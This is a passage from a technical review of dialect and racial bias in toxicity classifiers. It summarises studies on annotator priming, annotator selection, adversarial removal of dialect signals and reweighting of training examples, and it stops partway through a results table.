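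Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Improve Model Robustness through Secondary Attribute Counterfactuals?*, had already made a related distinction between comments that describe a group and comments directed at a person or group. In their example, "Seeking transgender rights is extreme" is directed and toxic, while "Transgender rights activists are labeled extremists" only reports what others call them. Perspective classified both comments as toxic.

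Swapping identity terms doesn't teach a model to distinguish attacks on a group from descriptions of it. Suppose that most training comments about women attack them and most comments about men merely describe them. Swapping the gender terms doesn't change the rest of the wording, and a model that learns to ignore gender may also become less sensitive to whether a comment is an attack. Balashankar and colleagues therefore wrote templates that vary both the identity and whether the comment is descriptive or directed, which gave them 130,721 sentences. They kept the penalty for different logits when only the identity changes, and added a term that rewards different logits when a comment changes from descriptive to directed and its label also changes. They also gave more weight to some under-represented combinations of identity and comment type.

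On real news-site comments, their method improved the overall AUC by 0.5% over an uncorrected model, and by 7% for comments that mention Black people. The improvements for comments about men, Jewish people and Muslims were also statistically significant. Compared with ordinary logit pairing, the method improved the AUC for descriptive comments about every group, but lowered it for directed comments about women, LGBT people and people with disabilities. The lower AUC could mean that the classifier missed more attacks on these three groups or that it gave higher scores to harmless remarks addressed to them. A separate model with 94.3% accuracy sorted the comments into descriptive and directed, so some of the differences may also reflect its mistakes.

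## 2019: dialect bias in the labels and the priming of annotators

A list of identity terms does not help with a harmless AAE post that names no group. In 2019, two studies of Twitter data found that classifiers flagged AAE tweets much more often than tweets in white-aligned English. One of the studies also tried to change how annotators labeled tweets by priming them, which means telling them a tweet's likely dialect, or its author's likely race, before they judge it.

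### Classifiers trained on five datasets

Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on each of five public Twitter datasets and compared how often each flagged tweets from two collections. One held 1.1 million tweets by users whose language was on average at least 80% black-aligned, according to the dialect estimator of Blogett and colleagues, and the other held 14.5 million tweets by users whose language was at least 80% white-aligned. The team used simple classifiers that weighted words and short phrases, because it expected any bias to come more from the training data than from the classifiers' design.

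Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy labelled the first of the five datasets themselves, and Waseem then recruited feminist and anti-racist activists to label a second, partly overlapping one. Jennifer Golbeck's team also labelled its own dataset. Crowdworkers labelled Davidson's 2017 dataset and the largest one, from Antigoni-Maria Founta's team. The table shows how often each classifier assigned its main abusive labels.

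| Training dataset | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem (activists) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

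The only exceptions were the racism labels in the first two datasets, which the classifiers hardly ever assigned. Having activists label the data did not prevent the disparity, so annotators' expertise in racism and sexism was not enough by itself.

These figures are flag rates and not false positive rates, because nobody had labelled the test tweets for abuse. Some of the gap could reflect real differences in how often the two groups write abusive tweets or use certain words. To check this, Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets that all contained the same word, first the reclaimed form of a racial slur and then a common sexist insult. Most of the disparities shrank and a few reversed. For example, the Founta classifier classified 91.2% of the black-aligned tweets with the reclaimed slur as hateful, compared with 93.0% of the white-aligned ones. It classified nearly all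 the others as abusive, so a site that removed both categories would have removed almost every tweet containing the word, from either group.

But these two words account for less than a quarter of the overall gap. The Founta classifier labeled 28.9% of black-aligned tweets and 14.1% of white-aligned ones hateful or abusive, a gap of 14.8 percentage points. The slur appeared in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and the insult in 1.7% and 0.5%. Even if the classifier flagged every tweet containing either word, those tweets would add at most 3.3 points to the gap.

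In a follow-up, *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) sorted the tweets in an abuse training dataset into topics. Two topics were especially common among the tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, and one was strongly associated with AAE.

### Dialect and the labels

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) compared the label on each tweet in the Davidson and Founta datasets with the estimated probability that the tweet was in AAE. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with "offensive" in the Davidson data and 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta data. Correlations with the more serious labels were much weaker, at −0.06 for "hate speech" and 0.14 for "hateful". The last figure depended largely on the reclaimed slur, and fell to 0.05 without the tweets that contained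 it. Almost all the other correlations persisted whichever single word the team excluded.

Such a correlation does not prove label bias, because both datasets came at least partly from keyword searches, which can skew a sample even if every label is correct.

Classifiers learned the association, whatever its origin. Sap and colleagues trained a neural network on each dataset and measured its errors on held-out tweets. The table shows how often the network assigned each label to tweets that should have had a different one.

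| Dataset | Label wrongly assigned | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Davidson | None | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Founta | None | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The network trained on the Davidson data thus classified as offensive almost half of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive. Some of those tweets appear to have been labelled hate speech, so the rate for harmless tweets may differ somewhat. The "None" rows show the opposite error, which was more common for white-aligned tweets. In the Founta data, the network gave the "None" label to 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled otherwise, though some of these were spam rather than abuse.

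Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. The Davidson network matched the labels on 94.3% of AAE tweets but only 87.5% of white-aligned ones, probably because annotators had labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive, so a classifier that flags nearly all of them will usually agree with the labels. If some of those labels are wrong, the true false positive rate is higher than the measured one.

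Sap and colleagues also ran both networks on tweets from outside the training datasets. On tweets grouped by estimated dialect, the Davidson network assigned an average probability of 38.7% to "offensive" for AAE and 18.5% for white-aligned English. On tweets that Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar collected from users who reported their own race in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. The survey comparison does not depend on the dialect estimator, so the estimator cannot have created the whole disparity. The gap was 6.5 percentage points in the survey data, compared with about 20 in the dialect data. A smaller gap would be expected if the classifier reacts to AAE and many African American users do not use it in most of their tweets.

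Neither comparison shows that the extra flags were mistakes. Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average, and acknowledged that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms. The error is clearer for individual phrases. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%, although the first is an ordinary, harmless way of saying the same thing in AAE.

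### Telling annotators the dialect

Perspective's annotators had seen only the text of each comment. Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators would judge AAE more leniently when primed to consider dialect or race. They chose 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets, covering different dialects and toxicity labels, and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, to rate them. A control group of 110 workers rated the tweets without priming, a separate group of 143 rated them with dialect priming, and a third group of 81 rated them with race priming. Each tweet received five ratings per condition.

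Workers in the control group saw the tweet after the words "A Twitter user tweeted". With dialect priming, a line such as "which our AI system thinks is in African American English" followed the tweet. With race priming, the introduction became "A Twitter user that is likely Black/African American tweeted". Both descriptions came from the estimator of Blodgett and colleagues, and workers could tick a box if the guess seemed wrong.

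Besides naming a dialect or a race, the instructions told workers in both priming conditions that "certain words are usually less toxic when used by a minority". They gave the reclaimed slur and the suffix "-ass" as examples, describing them as harmless in AAE or when Black people say them. The published race-priming instructions also contain sample answers, which mark both tweets attributed to Black authors "No" under "Toxic" and most of those attributed to white authors "Yes".

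Workers then said whether the tweet seemed offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. These are their answers for the AAE tweets:

| Question | Condition | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone | Control | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% |
| Offensive to anyone | Dialect priming | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| Offensive to anyone | Race priming | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% |
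| Offensive to you | Control | 26.9% | 12.5% | 60.6% |
| Offensive to you | Dialect priming | 23.2% | 12.8% | 64.0% |
| Offensive to you | Race priming | 18.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% |

Both kinds of priming significantly reduced ratings of "offensive to anyone". Race priming produced fewer "yes" answers than dialect priming but more "maybe" answers. With "yes" counted as 1 and "maybe" as 0.5, the average fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both conditions. For "offensive to you", only race priming had a significant effect, lowering the average from 0.33 to 0.25.

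This is good evidence that the labels depend on what annotators know about the author, or think they should say about them. The tweets were the same in each condition, so skewed sampling cannot explain the change. The size of the change is less certain, because each worker gave many ratings (by simple division, an average of about 61 in the control group and 83 with race priming), and one person's ratings tend to be alike. Sap and colleagues report only a t test, which can overstate certainty if it treats all the ratings as independent. They also do not report assigning workers to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may have contributed to the change.

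### Whether the primed labels are more accurate

Fewer "offensive" answers are an improvement only if the tweets are harmless. The sample included tweets that earlier annotators had labelled hateful or abusive, but the published results do not separate them from the rest. Priming may have reduced mistakes about harmless tweets, led annotators to excuse real abuse, or both. To find out, researchers would need people who know AAE well to judge the same tweets independently, and then compare the effect of priming on the harmless tweets with its effect on the abusive ones.

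Hidden abuse would also matter to AAE speakers, who can be its targets. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, warn that making a system less sensitive to a dialect to reduce false positives also reduces protection for the people who speak it. Their warning concerns moderation systems in general, and they did not test priming.

The published chart also covers only AAE tweets, not white-aligned ones, so one can't calculate how much priming narrowed the gap between the dialects. If the instructions made workers more lenient towards every tweet, some of the effect would not be a reduction in dialect bias.

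It is also unclear why the workers changed their answers. They may have learned something about AAE, or they may have followed a strong hint about which answers the researchers wanted. About 75% of them were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that a wish not to seem prejudiced could have influenced the ratings. Only race priming, which showed the author's likely race directly above the tweet, significantly changed workers' reports of their own reactions. This result is consistent with workers wanting to appear unprejudiced, but also with workers sincerely reconsidering tweets they had misread.

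Garg and colleagues say that background information about speakers can help annotators recognise that an apparently offensive term is harmless, but can also trigger their biases and lead them to label a minority's conversation hateful. Average ratings fell in the 2019 experiment, so any such reaction was weaker than the leniency. The reaction could be stronger among annotators with different attitudes or less explicit instructions.

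Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the primed labels, so their experiment did not test whether priming reduces a classifier's false positives. A classifier trained on those labels might produce fewer false positives on new AAE tweets, or it might not, because the data would still lack other harmless AAE. There appears to be no published replication, no published classifier trained on primed labels, and no direct test of whether priming makes annotators miss abuse written in AAE. In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues still cited only the original result as evidence that annotators label differently when told the dialect.

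Priming did not become routine even in closely related work. For their next dataset, *Social Bias Frames* (2019), Sap and several of the same colleagues collected judgements on 44,671 posts. They kept the question about whether a post could be offensive to anyone, because it catches more potentially offensive posts, but their account of the annotation mentions no priming. Instead, they asked workers to guess whether a post's author belonged to a minority group that the post mentioned, though agreement beyond chance on this question was low. Of the workers, 82% were white and 4% Black, and the paper warns users of the data about possible dialect bias in the labels. Later researchers also tried relabelling AAE tweets automatically to avoid a new round of human labelling, as in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*.

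### Choosing different annotators

Priming relies on annotators to take account of a community they may not know. Developers could instead recruit annotators from that community, or avoid annotators whose beliefs make them misjudge it. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested both ideas in two studies.

In the first study, 641 participants, about 80 of them Black, rated 15 posts, including five in AAE that contained no swearing or slurs. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, but with so few Black participants, the study could have missed a modest difference. In the second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, including 270 in AAE that could also contain vulgar words. Two Black annotators, two white liberals and two white conservatives rated each post. Annotators' race again made no significant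 difference to their ratings of the AAE posts.

Annotators' beliefs had only a small effect on their ratings of AAE posts. In the first study, participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call AAE posts racist (a correlation of 0.09), and no belief significantly predicted how offensive participants found the posts. In the second, conservative annotators rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist. The link between conservatism and racism ratings was stronger for posts containing the reclaimed slur, which suggests that part of the problem is disagreement about that word.

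Racist beliefs were much more strongly associated with ratings of anti-Black posts. In the first study, they correlated at −0.51 with offensiveness ratings, so people with such beliefs were far less likely to recognise these posts as offensive. Screening annotators by their beliefs could therefore reduce missed abuse and might also slightly reduce false positives on AAE, but it would probably not remove the dialect gap. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues point out that some earlier dataset builders had chosen crowdworkers for their liberal views or given them detailed instructions, and that researchers still found bias against AAE in some of these datasets.

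Studies that compare annotators by race or other identities have not found differences in a consistent direction either. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Black participants rated the same comments as significantly more offensive than other groups did. In the hate-speech dataset analysed in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), scores averaged 0.07 for white annotators and 0.03 for non-white annotators, a tiny difference given the standard deviation of about 2.3. Neither result is specific to AAE, but they make it unsafe to assume that labels from Black annotators will produce fewer flags.

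Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, went further and trained classifiers on labels from different groups of annotators. They presented this as an extension of priming that uses annotators' own experience instead of asking them to imagine someone else's. An African American group, an LGBTQ group and a control group of people who belonged to neither rated the same 25,500 news-site comments. The team had selected two-thirds of the comments because they mentioned African American or LGBTQ people. Each comment received five ratings from each group.

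The African American and control groups did not differ significantly in how likely they were to call a comment toxic, and LGBTQ raters were slightly more likely to do so than the control group. But both specialised groups disagreed with the control group on many individual comments, rating some more toxic and others less. On about 12% of comments, each specialised group's average rating differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Every control rater who saw the sarcastic comment "In other words, he's not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist" called it toxic, while none of the African American raters did.

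The team then trained the same kind of model on each group's labels. The table gives the AUC on template sentences, on HateCheck (a set of hateful and harmless test cases) and on ordinary news comments.

| Test | Control labels | African American labels | LGBTQ labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.987 |
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.709 | 0.792 |
| News comments | 0.903 | 0.914 | 0.869 |

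No group's labels gave the best results on every test. A general pool of raters labelled the news comments, so a model may score worse on that test for agreeing with a minority group when the general pool did not. The results for individual identity terms on the template sentences matter more for false positives. On these, the model trained on African American raters' labels had a better BPSN AUC than the control model for "muslim" but a worse one for "gay" and "queer". The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did better than the control on all three terms, though only slightly for "gay". Goyal and colleagues did not select comments in AAE, so their results do not show whether African American raters would have corrected the dialect errors.

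More recent work matches annotators to the group each post is about. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 6,822 posts, many with an invented conversation around them. Three members of the group mentioned and three outsiders rated each post. The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm that members did not, particularly in posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members recognised.

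A model trained on group members' labels agreed with members on 75.2% of the test posts, compared with 72.3% for a model trained on outsiders' labels and 74.9% for one trained on a majority vote of both. The test set had only 669 posts, so the difference between the members' model and the majority-vote model is about two posts. The test also used members' judgements as the correct answers, which favours the model trained on them. Suvarna and colleagues reported accuracy but not false positive rates, and their posts were machine-written text about minority groups. The results support including group members among the annotators, but they provide little evidence about harmless AAE written by people.

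Even careful matching by group leaves disagreements within the group. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that members of the same community judge reclaimed slurs differently, so dividing annotators into insiders and outsiders is not enough. In *Who and What?* (2026), the only annotator characteristics that consistently predicted toxicity ratings were attitudes to the post itself, such as whether the annotator was fine with seeing it or wanted it removed. Developers can't easily use these attitudes to choose annotators in advance, because they are nearly another rating of the post.

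Replacing human annotators with language models does not avoid the problem, since 18 of the 19 models tested in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) rated texts in AAE as more toxic than texts in Standard American English.

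## 2020: adversarial training to remove dialect signals

New labels are slow and expensive to collect, and primed annotators may not give more accurate ones. Since African American English (AAE) correlates with toxic labels, a classifier may flag a tweet partly because its words mark the dialect. Xia and colleagues kept the existing labels and tried to prevent this with adversarial training. A second model tries to recognise AAE from the classifier's internal representation of a tweet, and the classifier is trained to make that harder. This should reduce the classifier's reliance on dialect while preserving the evidence of abuse.

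### How the training works

The system's encoder, H, turns the words of a tweet, x, into a list of numbers, H(x). The toxicity classifier, C, uses H(x) to predict the annotators' label, y, and the adversary, D, uses it to predict whether the tweet is in AAE, z. Xia and colleagues knew of no dataset with labels for both toxicity and dialect, so they took z from the estimator of Blodgett and colleagues. They report counting a tweet as AAE if its estimated probability was at least 80%.

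In the first phase they trained the encoder and the classifier in the ordinary way, without the adversary:

minimise over H and C: Σ L(C(H(x)), y)

L is the penalty for a bad prediction. By the end of this phase, the encoder has picked up whatever helps predict the labels, including signs of dialect.

The second phase alternates between two steps. The encoder first stays fixed while the adversary learns to recognise AAE:

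minimise over D: (1/N) Σ L(D(H(x)), z)

Then the adversary stays fixed while the encoder and the classifier change:

minimise over H and C: (1/N) Σ [α L(C(H(x)), y) + (1 − α) L(D(H(x)), 0.5)]

N is the number of tweets. The first term rewards correct toxicity predictions. The second rewards representations that lead the adversary to give every tweet a 50% probability of being AAE. This is a better target than making the adversary always wrong, because reversing its predictions would then reveal the dialect.

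The weight α balances predicting the labels against hiding the dialect. Xia and colleagues set it to 0.05, which gives hiding the dialect 19 times as much weight. With a large α, the model overfitted and its validation accuracy dropped sharply, while an α near zero severely reduced accuracy even on the training data.

### Opposite results on two datasets

Xia and colleagues trained models with and without the adversary on the Founta and Davidson datasets. They tested each model on AAE tweets from its own dataset and on 20,000 tweets from a separate AAE corpus. They assumed the separate tweets were harmless because hate speech is rare. A rough check supported this, as about 2% of those tweets contained one of 20 hate-speech words, compared with about 20% in the toxicity datasets. The table shows how often the models wrongly assigned each label to AAE tweets.

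| Training data | Test tweets | Label | No adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Founta, AAE | Abusive | 20.94% | 17.69% |
| Founta | Founta, AAE | Hateful | 3.23% | 2.60% |
| Founta | Separate AAE corpus | Abusive | 16.44% | 14.29% |
| Founta | Separate AAE corpus | Hateful | 5.03% | 4.52% |
| Davidson | Davidson, AAE | Offensive | 38.27% | 42.59% |
| Davidson | Davidson, AAE | Hate speech | 0.70% | 2.06% |
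| Davidson | Separate AAE corpus | Offensive | 23.68% | 24.34% |
| Davidson | Separate AAE corpus | Hate speech | 0.28% | 0.83% |

With the Founta data, the adversary removed about 15% of the wrong "abusive" labels on the dataset's own AAE tweets and 13% on the separate corpus. Overall accuracy fell only from 81.2% to 80.3%, and the F1 score rose slightly. With the Davidson data, every false positive rate went up.

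Xia and colleagues attribute the Davidson result to the test set. Annotators had labelled 97% of its AAE tweets toxic, leaving only 49 on which the FPR could improve, compared with 71% labelled toxic in the Founta test set. This is a reasonable explanation for the Davidson test tweets but not for the separate corpus, where 20,000 tweets could have shown an improvement and the rates still rose. The training data may be the more basic problem. If nearly all of its AAE tweets are also labelled toxic, the classifier has almost no examples of harmless AAE to learn from, and removing dialect signals does not add any.

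The results also depend heavily on how AAE is defined. If 49 tweets are less than 3% of the AAE test tweets, the test set must have contained more than 1,600 AAE tweets. But *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021), which adds a specialist model for AAE instead of hiding the dialect, found only 74 AAE tweets among 2,470 in its Davidson test set with the same 80% cut-off. The classifier misflagged no harmless tweets among the 74. The two teams almost certainly applied the cut-off differently, so Davidson FPRs from different papers are not comparable.

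Even the Founta result doesn't show whether the disparity shrank, because the main tables give no FPR for tweets in other dialects. If the FPR for those tweets fell by as many points, the gap stayed the same and the adversary only made the classifier flag fewer tweets overall. The classifier probably did flag somewhat fewer tweets overall, because Xia and colleagues chose the version of each model with the lowest FPR on validation data, and adversarial training gave them extra versions to choose from. They also found that versions with a lower FPR were often less accurate.

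### Whether the dialect signal is gone

The adversary's accuracy at recognising AAE fell by only about 6 to 10 points on one dataset and 2 to 5 on the other, which left much of the dialect information in place. Training for longer did not solve this, because toxicity accuracy dropped sharply after six epochs (passes through the data) on Davidson and eight on Founta. Using several adversaries at once usually made AAE harder to recognise but did not reliably lower the FPR.

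An adversary's failure to predict an attribute is also weak evidence that the information is gone, as Elazar and Goldberg (2018) had already shown in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained models to predict the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user, and used an adversary to hide the author's race. Their race labels came from Blodgett and colleagues' estimator, so in practice the adversary was hiding dialect. Half of the tweets were in each dialect, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

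After training, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new model, the attacker, to recover the dialect from its output. In the sentiment task, the original adversary's accuracy had fallen to 49.0%, but the attacker reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in training. In the mention task, the attacker reached 63.1%. Attackers had reached 64.5% and 71.5% on the two tasks, respectively, when the encoder was trained without an adversary, so adversarial training removed some of the dialect signal but far from all of it.

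The difference arises because the encoder only has to defeat its current adversary. A new model can find patterns that the old one missed or stopped using. Elazar and Goldberg found that the attackers' consistent successes involved rarer words, which probably appear too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to hide them. Attackers recognised tweets such as "Naw im cool" and "Going over Bae house" almost every time.

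Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn the task. Elazar and Goldberg also tested a sentiment dataset in which dialect and label were correlated, as they are in toxicity data. On that dataset, the attacker's accuracy was 60.6% with one adversary and 58.6% with five, while larger adversaries increased the leakage.

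*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) later cast doubt on part of this evidence. It tested attackers that had recovered writers' gender and age, and found that they mostly did little better than guessing on texts from other collections. They had learned quirks of one sample, which would not bias decisions about new texts. The study did not retest race. The dialect signal did carry over to unseen tweets, but those came from the same corpus, so its strength elsewhere is unknown. Recovering a signal also doesn't prove that the toxicity classifier uses it, which is another reason to measure the error rates directly.

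### The cost of hiding the dialect completely

If a representation contained no information about dialect, a classifier that used only that representation would have to flag the same share of tweets in every dialect. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a minimum cost for this:

Err₁ + Err₂ ≥ |p₁ − p₂|

Err₁ and Err₂ are the shares of each group's tweets that the classifier gets wrong, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares that carry a toxic label. If the classifier flags the same share q of each group, it must get at least |q − p₁| of the first group wrong and at least |q − p₂| of the second. These two minimums add up to at least |p₁ − p₂|.

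In the Founta test set, 71% of AAE tweets are labelled toxic. Suppose, for illustration, that 31% of other tweets are too. If a classifier flags both groups at the same rate, its error rates on the two groups must add up to at least 40 percentage points. For example, if it flagged 51% of each group, it would at best miss toxic-labelled tweets making up 20% of all AAE tweets and wrongly flag harmless-labelled tweets making up 20% of the others. Adversarial training can therefore equalise flagging rates partly by making the classifier flag more harmless tweets in white-aligned English.

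These errors are disagreements with the labels. If the labels are biased against AAE, the measured loss of accuracy overstates the real one.

Hiding the dialect only partly allows a lower error, because the minimum error falls by whatever difference in flag rates remains. This fits the results of Xia and colleagues, in which accuracy fell little at first and sharply later. Equal flag rates also do not ensure equal error rates. Zhao and Gordon used an adversary to train a model on census data to predict whether people had a high income while hiding their gender. The strongest setting cut the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income from 18.9 points to 2.8, and raised the overall error from 15.7% to 20.1%. The difference between men's and women's error rates hardly changed, from 11.5 points to 11.2.

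### Later adversarial models for AAE

Two later studies report results for each dialect, and in both studies the gap closed largely because the models flagged more white-aligned tweets. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (Iftimie and Zinn, 2020) applied Xia's alternating method to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT. It also tested gradient reversal, which trains all three parts together but reverses the adversary's corrections before they reach the encoder. The study used the Founta data with equal numbers of AAE and white-aligned tweets, first with each dialect's original mix of labels and then with the same mix for both.

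The table adds up the tweets that each model wrongly labelled abusive or hateful. The underlying figures, which Iftimie and Zinn call false positive rates, appear to be shares of all the tweets in a dialect, since in the two-label version they and the accuracy add up to 100%. They also include some cases where a model confused "abusive" and "hateful" tweets.

| Label mix in training | Method | AAE | White-aligned | Gap |
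|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No adversary | 11.6% | 5.3% | 6.3 points |
| Original | Alternating | 11.4% | 5.0% | 6.4 points |
| Original | Gradient reversal | 10.8% | 4.7% | 6.1 points |
| Same for both dialects | No adversary | 12.2% | 7.2% | 5.0 points |
| Same for both dialects | Alternating | 13.0% | 10.5% | 2.5 points |
| Same for both dialects | Gradient reversal | 12.0% | 8.9% | 3.1 points |

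With the original mix, the adversaries barely changed the gap. With the same mix for both dialects, the alternating method halved it, but the classifier did slightly worse than before on AAE tweets and much worse on white-aligned tweets. When Iftimie and Zinn merged the labels into two, abusive and harmless, neither method made much difference.

The dialect results also show that an adversary's low accuracy can be misleading. With the original mix, the alternating method lowered the adversary's average accuracy across the two dialects to 28%. Reversing every answer would have given 72%, so the representation still carried plenty of information about dialect.

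In *AAEBERT* (2022), Okpala, Cheng and colleagues tested adversarial training on eight datasets and three pretrained models. They first trained a version of BERT on about 1.3 million AAE tweets. This model, also called AAEBERT, assigned the dialect labels. It also supplied half of the adversary's input, and the toxicity classifier's representation supplied the other half. This design is odd because the adversary could in principle predict the dialect from AAEBERT's half alone, even if the classifier's representation contained no dialect information.

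Okpala and colleagues then compared the average probability of each abusive label on 999 black-aligned and 999 white-aligned tweets. These are some of the results for BERTweet, a model pretrained on tweets:

| Training data and label | Black-aligned, before | Black-aligned, after | White-aligned, before | White-aligned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 0.476 | 0.744 | 0.179 | 0.682 |
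| Founta, abusive | 0.302 | 0.215 | 0.148 | 0.199 |
| HatEval, hate | 0.107 | 0.265 | 0.053 | 0.214 |

Okpala and colleagues judged the method by the ratio between the groups, which improved from 2.65 to 1.09 for the Davidson data. But the ratio came close to 1 because the model rated most tweets from both groups as probably offensive. The white-aligned average rose in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and label, and the black-aligned average fell in only 13. The benefit was most consistent for the Founta data, where the black-aligned average fell for both labels in all three models. The test tweets had no toxicity labels, so these averages are not false positive rates. Okpala and colleagues say that performance fell at the adversary strength they used, but they give no accuracy figures for the corrected models.

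*Differential Tweetment* (2021) likewise found that results depended on the dataset. Adversarial training and a method that resamples the training data reduced bias against AAE in many cases, but their effects on bias and accuracy varied widely, so it is hard to predict how either would work on another site's posts.

There appears to be no new adversarial study of AAE and toxicity from 2025 or 2026, although Iftimie and Zinn's 2020 report went online in 2025. Recent work on dialect bias in language models uses other techniques. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations instead of training it against an adversary. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) studies the traits that models attribute to people who write tweets. It trains a model on pairs of tweets with the same meaning in AAE and Standard American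 English, using the model's original score for the standard version as the target for both. This fixed target discourages the model from closing the gap by rating the standard version more harshly, but it treats the original score for that version as correct.

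## 2020: reweighting the training examples

Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others in the loss, without changing the text, the labels or the model's design. For example, if harmless comments containing "gay" are too rare in the data, a developer can count each of them twice instead of looking for more. Two teams tried this on toxicity data in 2020. Zhang and colleagues based the weights on identity terms, while Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, based them on two-word phrases.

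### Deriving the weights

Zhang and colleagues start from a hypothetical population of texts in which identity terms do not predict toxicity. They treat the dataset as a biased sample from that population, in which some combinations of term and label were more likely to be selected than others. An example with half the usual chance of selection should therefore count twice in training.

Nobody knows those chances, but a developer who makes four assumptions can calculate the weights from the dataset itself. Q stands for probabilities in the imagined world and P for probabilities in the dataset. Each example has a text x, a label y and identity terms z, and S = 1 means the example was selected.

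- The dataset is the selected part of the imagined world: P(·) = Q(· | S = 1).
- In the imagined world, identity terms and labels are independent: Q(y | z) = Q(y).
- Selection depends on the label and the identity terms but not on the rest of the text, and every example has some chance of selection: Q(S = 1 | x, y, z) = Q(S = 1 | y, z) > 0.
- Selection does not change how common each identity term is: P(z) = Q(z).

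The weight of an example is then

w = Q(y) / P(y | z)

This is the label's share in the imagined world divided by its share among the dataset's examples with the same terms. The proof begins by using the first assumption and Bayes' rule to rewrite the denominator:

P(y | z) = Q(y | z) × Q(S = 1 | y, z) / Q(S = 1 | z)

Under the second assumption, Q(y | z) equals Q(y), which cancels out of the weight. Under the fourth, Q(S = 1 | z) equals the average chance of selection, Q(S = 1). This leaves

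w = Q(S = 1) / Q(S = 1 | y, z)

So an example's weight is the average chance of selection divided by its own chance of selection. The third assumption makes an example's own chance the same for all texts with the same label and terms, so w also equals Q(x, y, z) / P(x, y, z), which is how common the example is in the imagined world divided by how common it is in the dataset. The weighted average loss on the dataset therefore has the same expected value as the ordinary average loss in the imagined world.

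In practice, Zhang and colleagues estimated P(y | z) with random forests, a standard type of classifier, and set Q(y) to the label's share in the whole dataset. The toxic shares of the Wikipedia comments, 57.4% for those containing "gay" and 9.6% overall, give these weights:

- toxic comments containing "gay": 0.096 / 0.574 ≈ 0.17
- harmless comments containing "gay": 0.904 / 0.426 ≈ 2.12

The roughly 498 toxic comments containing the word then count as 83, and the 370 harmless ones count as 785. The total remains 868, but the toxic share falls to 9.6%. The actual weights vary around these values because Zhang and colleagues included comment length in z for this dataset.

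The second assumption is an ideal that real comments may not match. People do attack gay users online, so the high share of toxic comments among those that mention gay people may be partly genuine. The third assumption fails if the missing harmless comments differ from those in the dataset. Extra weight on comments about marriage law, for example, may not help a classifier judge comments in which people describe their own lives. The fourth assumption matters least, because Zhang and colleagues show that, with enough data, a suitable model would learn the same relation between text and label without it.

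### Results against balancing and swapping

Zhang and colleagues compared their weights with gender swapping on a dataset of sexist tweets, and with added harmless comments on the Wikipedia data and on 1.8 million news-site comments released by Jigsaw. These are averages over ten runs:

| Dataset | Method | AUC on original test data | AUC on templates | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference |
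|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist tweets | None | 0.920 | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.204 |
| Sexist tweets | Gender swapping | 0.911 | 0.651 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Sexist tweets | Weights | 0.897 | 0.686 | 0.057 | 0.086 |
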